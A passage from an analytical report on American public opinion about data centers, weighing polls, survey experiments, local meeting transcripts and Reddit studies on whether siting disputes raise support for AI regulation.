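*Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) did not find that states with many data centers were the most hostile to them. Such a pattern would be expected if hosting data centers turned people against them. The paper's March 2026 survey asked 2,187 people about national, state and county bans on data centers. A national ban was supported by 35% and opposed by 20%, while 45% were unsure. People who did not support a national ban were then asked about a state ban, and those who supported neither were asked about a county ban.

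| Type of ban supported | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| National | 35% |
| National or state | 46% |
| National, state or county | 52% |

Support for a national or state ban was high in Virginia, Texas and Ohio, which have many data centers, but many people there were unsure. Support was overwhelming in Maine and Vermont, but also in Georgia, which has slightly more existing and planned data centers than Ohio.

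Most of these state results are based on very few respondents. If respondents were spread across states in proportion to population, the sample included about 57 Virginians, nine people from Maine and four from Vermont. Even the Virginia figure would have a margin of error of at least 13 points. An earlier Caltech survey by Clark and Halsey found little difference in opposition among California, New York, Texas and Florida, whose larger populations allow somewhat firmer estimates.

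About 10% of the sample gave answers that are hard to reconcile, supporting both some kind of ban and a data center in their county. Clark and colleagues conclude that these people did not understand what a ban would do. Some of them may instead have wanted to slow construction nationally while accepting one project they thought was worthwhile.

Separate polls in each state avoid tiny samples, but pollsters word their questions differently. Pluribus News reported 72% opposition in Maine and 47% in both Georgia and California. In Ohio, an Emerson College poll found 55% opposed to construction near them, while a Fox News poll found 65% opposed to data centers built to support AI. The two Ohio polls differed by 10 points, more than the 8-point gap between Emerson's Ohio figure and the figures for Georgia and California.

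Local bans are also a poor substitute for surveys. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had banned data centers and only one Texas county had. Local governments in the two states have different powers, and officials do not always act on what residents want.

### Imagined distance in New Jersey

Some polls ask each person about data centers in several places. These polls measure how opinions change with a data center's hypothetical location, not how people who live near data centers differ from people who do not. In a Stockton University poll released in October 2026, 65% of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in their own communities (New Jersey Globe, 2026). Voters were evenly divided over data center development nationally, according to a university announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

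The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the Benefits* (2026) gives more detail from a September survey of 1,004 adults in the state.

| Location of the data center | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own town or city | 72% | 54% | 21% |
| A neighboring county | 64% | 42% | 26% |
| Anywhere in the state | 62% | 39% | 30% |

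At least 10% of New Jersey adults oppose a data center in their own town but not elsewhere in the state, which is close to the strict definition of a NIMBY. Most opponents object to both, though less strongly when the data center is farther away. Support for a data center in one's own town ranges from 14% among Democrats to 34% among Republicans, a larger gap than the difference in average support between the two locations.

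These results are compatible with Pew's. Almost everyone might prefer that a data center go somewhere else, including people who already live near one. If so, a pollster who asks how people would feel about a data center nearby or farther away will find a gap, but a pollster who compares actual neighbors with everyone else will not.

People who live far from data centers can also face higher electricity bills because of them. *Most N.J. Voters Would Support Local Data Center Bans*, an April poll by Stockton University, found that 81% of New Jersey voters were very or somewhat concerned about data centers' effect on electricity costs. New Jersey shares the PJM grid with Virginia, so a data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey. In Milltown's survey, more people were concerned about rising energy bills than about the local environment. People who mainly fear higher bills have little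 reason to oppose a nearby data center more than a distant one.

### Why neighbors might look like everyone else

Hosting a data center could change residents' attitudes even though people who live near one hold views similar to those of people who do not. Companies prefer places with cheap land, available power and welcoming officials, and they often withdraw where residents resist. Data centers therefore tend to open where opposition was already weaker. Suppose 40% of residents in those places opposed data centers beforehand, compared with 50% elsewhere. If hosting then raised opposition by 10 percentage points, a survey would find 50% opposed in both groups.

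Residents also choose where to live. People who dislike the noise may move away, and the buyers who replace them may mind it less. Electricians and technicians may move closer for work. These moves would make neighbors more favorable on average, even if no one changed their mind. The comparison can also be biased in the opposite direction, because many existing data centers are in cities, where more people vote for Democrats, and Democratic voters are more opposed.

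*What AI Speaks for Your Community* (Wu, Han and Ren, 2025) compares two counties that host data centers, Loudoun County and Taylor County, Texas, where the Stargate campus is. Instead of surveying real residents, it had language models answer a questionnaire as simulated ones. The simulated Texans were more supportive, but the answers depended heavily on the model. Of the Texans simulated by Alibaba's Qwen, 91% were positive about a data center's economic effects, while most residents simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5 thought the effects would be mixed. The paper presents the method as a screening tool and warns that it may not substitute for asking the community.

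### How many neighbors a survey needs

Annenberg already has data on views of AI regulation, and its researchers could compare those views by distance from a data center if they knew roughly where each respondent lived. But only about 53 of the 1,320 people in its summer survey would live near a planned data center and not near an operating one. The table shows the smallest gap in demand for more AI regulation that a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes that about 68% of people want more regulation and that weighting reduces precision as much as it did for Annenberg. The comparison group is people with no existing or planned data center within five miles.

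| Survey size | People near any data center, existing or planned | People near only a planned one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,320, as in Annenberg's summer survey | 9 points | 24 points |
| 8,512, as in Pew's January survey | 4 points | 9 points |

Disputes could therefore raise demand for AI regulation by 15 points among people who live near a planned data center but not an existing one, and a survey the size of Annenberg's would probably miss the increase. Surveying host communities directly would provide enough respondents. To account for earlier differences between communities, researchers would also have to interview the same residents before and after a developer announced a project, and do the same in similar towns without one. Many places would still suit such a study, because 39% of planned data centers are in counties that had none as of February 2026.

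## Survey experiments: what moves opinion, and in which direction

Comparing places can mislead because communities that host data centers differ from other communities in ways that may also affect what residents think of AI. If researchers randomly assign people to read about different projects, the groups are alike on average, so any difference in their answers must come from what they read or from chance.

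In POLITICO's January 2026 poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data center would support another one nearby, compared with 31% of people at least 20 miles from one (Plautz and Marshall 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). Comparing places this way doesn't show whether living near a data center increased support, because most data centers are in cities, and city residents might have been more willing to accept one anyway.

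Survey experiments on data centers mostly test what people consider when they judge one and what would make them accept it. No published experiment seems to have randomly exposed people to a local project and then measured their support for AI regulation.

### A building or a symbol of AI

Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, concluded that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other large industrial projects. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia concluded instead that Americans are judging the AI industry when they judge data centers. If the institute is right, zoning disputes over data centers are partly about AI and could easily affect what residents want from AI law.

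YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for Ansolabehere in November 2025. It asked whether they would support or oppose four kinds of facility in their area, and how they expected a large facility to affect the local economy, employment, pollution, power prices and quality of life. Ansolabehere converted the answers about support into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports these scores.

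| Facility | Average score |
|---|---|
| E-commerce warehouse | .61 |
| Car factory | .57 |
| Data center | .51 |
| Petrochemical plant | .37 |

About 40% of respondents supported a local data center and 32% opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). If no one on either side had felt strongly, the average support score would have been about .52. The actual score was slightly lower, which suggests that strong opponents already outnumbered strong supporters by a few points.

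Most respondents expected both costs and benefits: 66% thought a data center would raise electricity prices, and nearly two-thirds thought it would create long-term jobs. Ansolabehere used regression to estimate how closely each belief was related to support when the others were held constant. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones, but that gap fell by about half once the analysis included the other beliefs. The Salata Institute reported that perceived quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, though Axios reported that it was twice as important as electricity prices.

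The Virginia experiment compared data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but that with data centers "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." The *Monitor* does not give the size of any difference between facilities. The institute has collected about 7,300 responses since June, including 3,200 in its June survey and 1,991 in a July study, so the experiment probably had around 2,000 participants. With 500 people per facility, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in support of about 9 points.

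| | Ansolabehere | National Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | Between June and October 2026 |
| Facilities compared with data centers | Petrochemical plants, car factories, e-commerce warehouses | Nuclear plants, landfills, distribution warehouses |
| What was random | No random assignment reported | The comparison between facilities |
| Conclusion | People weigh local benefits and burdens | People judge the AI industry |

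Both studies came from universities, and neither names an outside sponsor. Axios calls Ansolabehere's survey a Harvard/MIT poll. The National Security Institute wants to reduce the public opposition it is studying, because it regards data centers as essential to American security and the opposition as an obstacle to AI dominance.

### Whether the date explains the disagreement

Opinion changed quickly between the two studies. In POLITICO polls, opposition to a data center near home nearly doubled between January and October 2026. People could have judged data centers like other projects in 2025 but differently in 2026.

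The firm Public First asked about support for several kinds of local development in two polls, one in January for POLITICO and one in August with the technology think tank ITIF.

| Development | Support in January | Support in August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 37% | 26% | −11 |
| Shopping mall | 49% | 42% | −7 |
| Warehouse | 50% | 44% | −6 |
| Road or highway | 53% | 48% | −5 |
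| Train station | 45% | 43% | −2 |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 36% | 35% | −1 |

Support for data centers fell by 11 points, compared with an average of about 4 for the other five. In January, data centers were about as popular as power plants, but by August they were 9 points less popular. The wording of the data center question changed, from specifying three miles in January to referring to the respondent's community in August. Still, attitudes toward data centers evidently diverged from attitudes toward the other five during 2026. The table doesn't show that AI was the reason, because news about water and electricity bills could have had the same effect.

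The date can't explain the whole difference, because some polls taken within weeks of Ansolabehere's found much more opposition. An Ipsos survey at the end of 2025 found that 47% would oppose an "AI data center" near their community, according to Tom's Hardware's *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*. Clark and Halsey, who also used YouGov, concluded from their December survey that AI data centers were unpopular. Both surveys referred to AI, while Ansolabehere's question apparently did not.

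### What mentioning AI does

In its June survey, the University of Virginia asked about a new local data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology." If the comparison of facilities used similar wording, people evaluating a data center would have read about AI, unlike people evaluating a landfill. Some of the apparent judgment on AI would then come from the wording. A fairer comparison would leave AI out, or mention it to only a random subset of the people evaluating a data center.

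The August poll by ITIF and Public First suggests that support for building more data centers in America depends on what they would be used for.

| Use | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Support for data centers was 11 points lower when they were described as being for AI training than when they were described as being for banking and similar services. The gap was 12 points among people planning to vote Democratic and 8 points among people planning to vote Republican. But 24% opposed data centers for everyday services, nearly three-quarters of the share who opposed them for AI training. If dislike of AI explained most of the opposition, describing the data centers as serving a familiar use should have reduced it more.

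By contrast, mentioning AI made only a 4-point difference in the Change Research poll. The two results are compatible if most people now assume that a data center is for AI. Mentioning AI would then give them little new information, but saying that the building is for banking would correct their assumption. Fewer people would have assumed this in late 2025. In POLITICO's January poll, roughly a quarter of respondents did not know what a data center was or gave a wrong answer about its main function, according to Plautz and Marshall.

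People also respond to who is promoting a data center. In the same January poll, 49% of Kamala Harris voters supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States, but only 28% supported a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centers. Among undecided voters, support fell from 36% to 15%. The second question added both Trump and AI, so the poll can't separate their effects, but the large drop among Harris voters looks like a response to a party cue.

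An experiment in Germany provides clearer evidence that people care about more than the building. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* used a conjoint design, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a hypothetical project at once and measure how much each affects support. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. This effect was large even compared with the effects of a substantial rise in electricity prices or a change in energy source. The operator's nationality does not change how much noise the servers make, so respondents were judging who would control the data center. They may not have been judging AI, and the experiment did not measure support for AI regulation.

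### What each method could have found

Ansolabehere's regression could not have shown that attitudes to AI mattered, because it did not include them. Any influence they had would have appeared under one of the beliefs it did include, most likely quality of life. Someone who distrusts AI may expect an AI company's building to make the town a worse place to live. In a regression that leaves out views of AI, the result is roughly:

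Estimated effect of quality of life = true effect + (*g* × *h*)

Here *g* is the effect of liking AI on support for a data center, and *h* is how much more common liking AI is among people who expect a better quality of life, with the other beliefs held constant. Suppose liking AI raises support by 40 points and is 30 points more common among those people. The regression would then add 0.40 × 0.30, or 12 points, to the apparent effect of expecting a better quality of life.

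People's answers about quality of life are also close to an overall judgment of the project. People may dislike a project because of noise, rising bills or the company behind it, and then say it would make life worse. A strong relationship between these answers and support is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that improving quality of life would change anyone's mind.

Random assignment in the Virginia experiment can show that people respond differently to a data center than to a landfill, but it can't show why. The institute has to infer the reason from what participants wrote or how they rated different considerations, and those answers were not randomly assigned.

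The reasons people gave in the institute's June survey depended heavily on how researchers asked for them. When the University of Virginia listed five factors, including AI development, close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five had influenced them. When it let people explain in their own words, opponents most often wrote "water," "resources" and "environment," even though the question had just mentioned AI. Similarly, few opponents mentioned AI when Gallup asked an open-ended question.

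Pollsters who emphasize electricity bills face the same difficulty. Mike Greenfield of Embold Research told Pluribus News, for *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, that growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs." Embold found that 71% of respondents opposed construction near them. Blue Rose Research, polling for the advocacy group Climate Power, showed voters random pairs of concerns about data centers and asked which worried them more. Voters chose utility costs in 64% of the matchups, according to Climate Power's *NEW POLLING*. The random pairs make this a fair ranking of concerns, but they don't show how many people would accept a data center if it didn't raise their bills.

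The two university studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ansolabehere mainly showed that data centers were neither unusually popular nor unusually unpopular in late 2025, but people could still have had unusual reasons for their views. The later polls make it likely that AI now adds to opposition. But the institute's claim that people are judging the whole AI industry seems too strong, because many object to water use and many oppose data centers built for ordinary services.

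### What people say they would accept

The University of Virginia's June survey also asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win their support. In the hypothetical, a technology company would negotiate with their local government to give every resident the rebate. The median answer was $10,000, while 22% would accept only sums above $1 million. The median was also $10,000 among people with household incomes below $75,000, but it was $25,000 for incomes from $75,000 to $150,000 and $50,000 for higher incomes.

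The University of Virginia calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is about a quarter of the cost of a $1 billion data center, but 2% of an $11 billion investment like Amazon's in Georgia. About 82% of the sample did not support a data center, so persuading half of them would raise support from 18% to about 59%. Nearly a fifth of all adults would still demand more than $1 million.

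These figures are a rough guide to what a company would have to pay. Respondents risked nothing by naming a high price, and a resident facing a real offer might settle for less or resent it as a bribe. About a fifth of the non-supporters had no opinion and may have been willing to accept less money than committed opponents. The institute did not offer people randomly chosen amounts to see how many accepted each one.

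The way residents receive the money may matter as much as the amount. In Loudoun County, data centers provide $10,000 in tax revenue per resident in less than four years, yet many voters don't notice a benefit, whereas a rebate would at least be visible to them.

The National Security Institute has also run an experiment on what companies should spend money on. It randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and measured their opinions before and after. The institute's October summary describes the design but doesn't say which investment did best. Unless one group read about no investment, the experiment can rank the investments but can't separate their effects from the effect of answering the same question twice.

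### How a higher bill changes support

In a January survey that POLITICO paid for, Public First asked people who were open to a local data center whether they would still support it if their monthly energy bills went up. Support fell by half with a $10 increase. At $25, 39% still supported the project and 48% opposed it, and at $50, almost 60% were opposed. Plautz and Marshall don't say the amounts were randomly assigned, so people may have judged $25 partly by comparison with $10.

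Increases of this size are realistic, since JLARC's forecast for Dominion's customers in Virginia falls within the same range. But people are also sensitive to costs unrelated to data centers. In a 2023 University of Chicago poll, a majority supported paying $1 a month to combat climate change, but only 43% supported paying $10.

Support seems much easier to lose than to gain. A $10 increase in monthly bills, or $120 a year, halved support among people open to a data center. The median non-supporter wanted $10,000, which would cover that increase for 83 years. The questions went to different people five months apart, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that keeping support by preventing a rise in bills would cost less than compensating people who are already opposed.

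### Guardrails and persuasive messages

Several polls found that conditions make data centers more acceptable. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, October 2026) reported that AI companies could reduce support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay for related electricity costs and lessen local environmental impacts. Semafor's summary of the poll names no sponsor. People who stop supporting a moratorium on data centers could still want strict AI laws.

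Fernandez (2026), in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'*, reported a survey in which three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers offset residents' costs. "More supportive" could mean anything from less hostile to enthusiastic. Even when the think tank Third Way asked about data centers that used no water and passed no electricity costs on to customers, only 43% of respondents supported building them in their state and 41% were opposed (*What's in It for Me?*).

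Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters in July. Clear rules for data centers were preferred by 57%, and a moratorium by 23% (ARI, 2026). The rules option included transparency, community input, public benefit funding and protection from higher bills, so its lead is not surprising. *Data Center National Polling* (ARI, 2026) reports that 71% wanted stronger rules or limits on construction, combining 42% who thought data centers were beneficial but needed stronger rules with 29% who thought communities should limit them. All these rules concern data centers, so the poll does not measure support for AI regulation.

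Message tests can look like experiments even when they have no comparison group. In May, the Rainey Center, a policy group, told 1,010 voters that modern data centers recycle water and asked whether knowing this changed their view. *Data Centers* (2026), the group's report, says that 37% became more supportive and 6% less, and concludes that opposition rests on misinformation. But 29% already had a favorable view of data centers. If all of them said they had become more supportive, only 8% of voters would have moved from a neutral or unfavorable view. Every respondent heard the statement, so there was no group to compare them with, and they could easily tell which answer it was meant to encourage.

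The Rainey Center had less success with arguments about AI itself. In the same poll, 60% thought AI would destroy jobs, and rebuttals changed few minds. Before a series of questions about AI and jobs, 57% were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities, and afterward 59% were. A company might therefore win a zoning vote by promising to recycle water without making residents any less worried about AI.

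### The missing experiment

The closest existing test measured how AI rules affect support for data centers, rather than how data centers affect attitudes toward AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute varied the AI rules attached to a data center and measured whether voters would accept it. Adding safety guardrails raised the share who would allow it from 21% to 47%. Support rose more than opposition fell because some undecided voters also moved to support.

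The AI Policy Institute also reports that over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans would accept a data center with guardrails. This figure probably comes from a separate question in which voters chose between a data center with guardrails and one without, and preferred the one with guardrails by 74% to 6%. The 47% figure measures acceptance better because those voters could also reject the data center. The institute conducted the poll itself and does not say whether it assigned the versions at random.

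To test whether a local data center project affects support for AI regulation, researchers could randomly assign people to read about a proposed data center in their own county, the same proposal in a distant state, or a warehouse of similar size nearby. Everyone would answer the same questions about AI law, such as whether companies should have to publish safety tests. If the local data center increased support for AI rules more than the distant one did, proximity would matter. If the warehouse had the same effect as the local data center, people might be reacting to nearby development in general.

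Such a study would need a large sample. The number of people required in each group is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share who already want more AI regulation and *d* is the smallest increase the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. If *p* is 68%, as in Annenberg's summer survey, detecting a 5-point increase takes about 1,400 people per group. Detecting a 3.4-point increase, the rise Annenberg estimated among people it interviewed twice, takes about 3,000 per group.

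Reading a paragraph is also very different from spending a year at zoning hearings. Many people live near a data center without knowing it, so a more realistic experiment could send accurate information about a real project to randomly chosen households nearby, then survey them and their neighbors about AI law several months later. Some recipients might start attending hearings or following the dispute, and the survey could show whether their views of AI regulation changed as a result.

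## What residents say at public meetings and online

Meeting transcripts, written comments and social media posts show what residents bring up without being prompted by a survey question. In these records, people mostly talk about land, electricity, water and how officials handled the project. Some object to AI itself, but nobody has counted how many. The published accounts contain hardly any calls for AI regulation.

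### Coding 1,707 meetings

For *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) collected nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings held in 48 states between 2007 and 2026. They searched for terms such as "data center" and "server farm" and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. They divided the relevant parts into about 10,000 blocks of ten sentences each. They coded 128 blocks by hand and gave these as examples to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which coded all the blocks for topic, speaker and tone.

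The model's topic codes matched the hand coding on 75% to 97% of blocks, depending on the topic, and its codes for type of speaker matched on 74% to 88%. Agreement on tone was 76%, but the model rarely confused opposition with support. It coded as positive only three of the 50 blocks that the researchers had coded as negative. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same 128 blocks they had given it as examples.

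The share of local meetings that mentioned data centers rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% since March 2026. Mentions of casinos, drug treatment clinics and sports arenas, which neighbors also tend to resist, changed little over the same period. These figures would exclude meetings where officials used only a project's code name, which may include some of the earliest discussions.

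Land use, electricity and water were among the most common topics, each appearing in roughly 25% to 40% of data center discussions. Jobs and taxes came up in 20% to 30%, and noise and traffic in 10% to 15%. Speakers were most negative about air quality and noise, and most positive about economic development.

### The gap between officials and residents

Rauh and colleagues measured net tone as the share of positive discussions minus the share of negative ones, leaving out neutral remarks. Net tone was nearly 25 points positive in meetings where only officials discussed data centers, and about 60 points negative in those where members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking.

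Part of that 85-point gap may come from which projects residents turn up to discuss. Few attend when nobody minds a plan, and officials may themselves be more critical of plans that attract many residents. The paper reports that residents are less supportive than officials when discussing the same proposals, but its published comparison is between types of meeting. The gap would also look too large if the model tended to mislabel hostile speakers as residents, though random mistakes in identifying speakers would make it look too small.

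*Real Fears, Travelling Facts* (Adhikari, 2026) analyzes 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers at local meetings between March and May 2026. Adhikari works for GatherGov, a company that collects meeting data. Members of the public were negative in 77% of their mentions, compared with 24% for officials. Most of the officials' mentions (66%) were neutral, which leaves about 10% positive.

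Some councils were much more favorable. In Seguin, Texas, council members mentioned Meta's data center 53 times without a negative remark and focused on what it would add to the tax base. This fits the prediction that officials become economically dependent on data centers before ordinary residents do, but it doesn't show whether those officials would also resist AI rules.

### Secrecy and non-disclosure agreements

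Secrecy was the main argument in four of the seven disputes that Gutierrez studied, and opponents also complained that public records were hard to get. In Indianapolis, Google's name stayed hidden behind a company called Deep Meadow Ventures for nearly six months, until a resident's records request led a reporter to Google.

Adhikari reports that residents of Hermantown, Minnesota, made similar complaints about another Google project. They said the city had quietly changed its zoning to allow the data center, never disclosed Google's involvement, and signed non-disclosure agreements that came to light only through records requests. John Gustafson, who lives nearby, told Heartland Signal (2025) that developers keep projects quiet until the last possible moment. "And by then, for many of the communities, it's too late," he said.

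People can also suspect secrecy where there was none. In Monroe County, Georgia, a dispute over a non-disclosure agreement turned out to involve a different Google project, and the county had publicly refused the agreement.

Other accounts also report complaints about secrecy. Reader Supported News' *Opposition to Data Centers* describes interviews in seven Michigan towns, where residents gave different reasons for opposing projects but were especially angry about the projects' scale, sudden appearance and secrecy. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a study of Georgia, lists a lack of transparency in siting among communities' central concerns. Rauh and colleagues cannot show how common the complaint is nationally because they had no category for secrecy, and their closest categories covered the terms of the deal with the developer and fairness in siting.

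Of the common complaints, secrecy seems the most likely to carry over to views on AI law, since laws such as California's require AI developers to disclose information. But residents often blame their own officials as well as the company. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, sums up residents' accounts by saying officials "have chosen tech billionaires over their own neighbors." Someone who believes that may want stricter rules for AI companies, or may doubt that any government would enforce them.

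### What people post on Reddit

On Reddit, people can raise subjects that a zoning board has no power over. *The Infrastructure Divide* covers 798 posts and 102,328 comments about data centers from more than a decade of Reddit discussion, ending in January 2026. A language model, DeepSeek v3.1, classified 31% of the posts as against data centers, 12% as in favor and 57% as neither. In total, opposing posts received 8.5 times as many comments as favorable ones, or a little over three times as many per post.

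Two people also labeled 300 of the posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with them averaged 0.66. The labeling rules probably inflated the count of opposing posts, because they counted a post as against data centers if it expressed concern about water or electricity, or if it only reported that a town had rejected a data center.

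The researchers then used software to group 243 opposing posts by their main argument.

| Main argument | Posts | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce resources, mainly water and power | 104 | 42.8% |
| Contested siting and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political opposition, including calls to pause construction | 31 | 12.8% |
| Political and corporate accountability, including who pays | 20 | 8.2% |
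| Not assigned | 5 | 2.1% |

The siting and secrecy group covers more than complaints about siting and secrecy. Its typical words include "grid," "planning" and "tax," and the study's main example is a complaint that the Canadian province of New Brunswick was seeking a data center while warning of power shortages. The share of opponents who complained about secrecy itself was therefore probably below 34.2%.

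The phrase "Bernie Sanders" drew more total upvotes and comments than any other phrase in opposing posts, though it appeared in only seven of them. Several of those posts reported the Vermont senator's call for a pause on new AI data centers. In the comments, the most popular phrases were mostly about power plants and cooling systems. A national politician's position can evidently bring people into the discussion, as the cue mechanism predicts, but their arguments are still about resources.

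### How often AI itself comes up

Neither study can show how often people object to AI. Rauh and colleagues had no category for AI, its risks or its regulation. Their "safety" category covered hazards such as fire and dangerous materials. The model would have recorded the tone of a resident's warning about chatbots, but not the subject.

The Reddit study's software put each post in only one group, based on the short explanation DeepSeek wrote for its classification rather than on the post itself. A post about water that also criticized AI would probably have ended up under resources. *The Infrastructure Divide* does quote comments that mention AI, including one from a person writing mainly about climate change who complained that "we can't opt out of AI while searching online, purchasing online."

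Other coded records point to local concerns. The most common in Adhikari's data were rates and energy (729 negative mentions), infrastructure (680) and water (560), though AI could appear further down the list. Gutierrez sorted opponents' arguments into five broad groups, none about AI.

Local reporting confirms that some residents raise AI. In Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, more than 20 people spoke at a June 2026 council meeting after a company proposed a 5 MW data center. Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026) presents the dispute as a sign of fear about AI's future, but reports that most speakers were concerned about noise and electricity. The project's size gives Axios' interpretation some support, since 5 MW is a modest demand on the grid, but even a small data center can bother neighbors with noise.

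In Vineland, New Jersey, about 100 people gathered to oppose both data centers and AI, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount over noise*. One man who lived about three miles from the site worried about asthma and utility costs. In Box Elder County, Utah, a resident told commissioners, "The world does not need more A.I. data centers." Reporters selected these examples, and they may be more likely to quote remarks about AI than remarks about local issues such as drainage.

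Meetings may also understate how much speakers care about AI, since a council can do little about how companies develop it.

Rauh and colleagues could learn more by adding AI to their coding instructions and recoding the same 10,000 blocks. They would need to distinguish between people who only call the building an "AI data center," people who object to AI, and people who ask for rules on AI. Many speakers give their names, so researchers could also check whether those who first complained about noise raised AI at later meetings. Such a pattern would be more direct evidence of generalization than any survey has provided.

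### Lessons that travel between towns

Residents already apply lessons from one data center to others. Opponents most often cite Morrow County, Oregon, where Amazon agreed in March 2026, without admitting guilt, to pay $20.5 million to settle a lawsuit over nitrate in groundwater. Amazon was one of 17 defendants, and the state had identified the pollution by 1990, about two decades before the county's first data center opened.

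Adhikari traced how the story changed as people repeated it. A speaker in Arlington, Washington, gave an accurate account but left out the other defendants. In Sedgwick County, Kansas, a speaker said the nitrates had caused rare cancers and miscarriages, although no official health study has been done. By the time the story reached a Michigan House committee, it included a 46% increase in rare cancers, a figure Adhikari could not find in any reporting. In Hermiston, Oregon, next to Morrow County, a council member calmly discussed adding a public safety fee to Amazon's contracts.

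Similarly, in six of the seven disputes Gutierrez studied, opponents objected not only to the project but also to the combined effect of data centers on the region, state or power grid. They generalized from one data center to the data center industry, but not to AI.

### Who is missing from the records

To speak at a hearing, people have to know about it, be free that evening and care enough to go. Miklian cites research showing that homeowners with time to attend have disproportionate influence over land-use decisions, so the transcripts probably underrepresent renters and people who work evenings. Many residents also learn about meetings too late. In 15 counties where local reporters gave the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, the median notice was 12 days.

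Residents seem more likely to take part where local news covers a project. Miklian counted the counties with recorded citizen action by the month a project was announced, and found 22 among the 95 where journalists had covered the project and 9 among the 96 where they had not. Coverage may have alerted residents, or protests may have attracted journalists.

The number of comments also differs from the number of people commenting, because some people and groups comment repeatedly. The group Stop The Hermantown Data Center appeared at local meetings at least seven times in three months. In Box Elder County, one woman submitted the online comment form 11 times, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *How do Box Elder County locals feel about the massive data center* (2026). The newspaper examined 355 comments from 310 county residents and found that 242 comments opposed the data center, seven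 supported it and 106 stated no opinion.

Of the comments that took a side, 97% were opposed, compared with 81% of people who took a side in Annenberg's summer survey. Great Lakes Now's *Are data centers the roads of the future* (2026) asks who supports these projects if opponents dominate meetings and social media. A Box Elder commissioner told a hostile crowd that many local people supported them. The comments can't show whether that is true, because their senders made up only about 0.5% of the county's population. Supporters who expect a small tax benefit have little reason to write in. Construction workers have more reason to speak up, and labor unions turned out in Hermantown to support the jobs.

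The format for public comment also affects how much opposition is recorded. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that Box Elder held its only formal public comment session on April 22, before many residents knew about the project. A transcript of that session would not include most of the opposition that appeared on the online form in the following two weeks.

Few of the recorded cases of successful opposition are in poorer communities. Of the 46 cancelled or stalled projects that Gutierrez identified, only two were in areas that ranked in the top fifth nationally for share of low-income residents. About nine would be expected if the projects were spread evenly. Poorer communities may find it harder to stop a project, or developers may propose fewer there. Gutierrez did not compare these projects with ones that went ahead, so the count can't show whether either explanation is right.

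Reddit leaves out different people than public meetings do. *The Infrastructure Divide* acknowledges that Reddit users are not representative of affected communities. Some of the posts also concern Canada or Britain. Supporters are especially hard to study on Reddit. The paper's thematic analysis included only 12 favorable posts, three of which were about stocks. The researchers also did not identify which users lived near a data center, so they could not separate complaints from host communities from those of people living elsewhere.

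## Five siting disputes and what the opponents did next

Meeting records don't cover what opponents do after the last hearing. If a data center dispute makes residents want AI regulation, some of the groups they formed should have taken it up afterward. Most of the opponents in the disputes below kept campaigning, and some joined statewide campaigns, but almost all their demands concerned data centers, such as who pays for them, how much water they use and what officials have to disclose. The main exception is a campaign leader in Virginia who also wanted oversight of AI's effects on society but thought it would have to wait.

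### Prince William County, Virginia

The Digital Gateway began in late 2020, when landowners along Pageland Lane, a rural road near Gainesville, approached county board members about selling to data center developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The plan grew to about 2,100 acres and as many as 37 buildings beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that opposed the project, estimated that it would need 3,000 to 6,000 MW, a range that includes what all of Virginia's data centers together used in 2024.

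Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board at the time, has defended the project as a way to make the county less dependent on taxing homes. The county budgeted for about $65 million in data center revenue in fiscal 2020 and expects about $550 million in fiscal 2027, even without the Digital Gateway. Residents could therefore oppose the Digital Gateway and still expect the county to receive data center money, which may have made the project easier to refuse.

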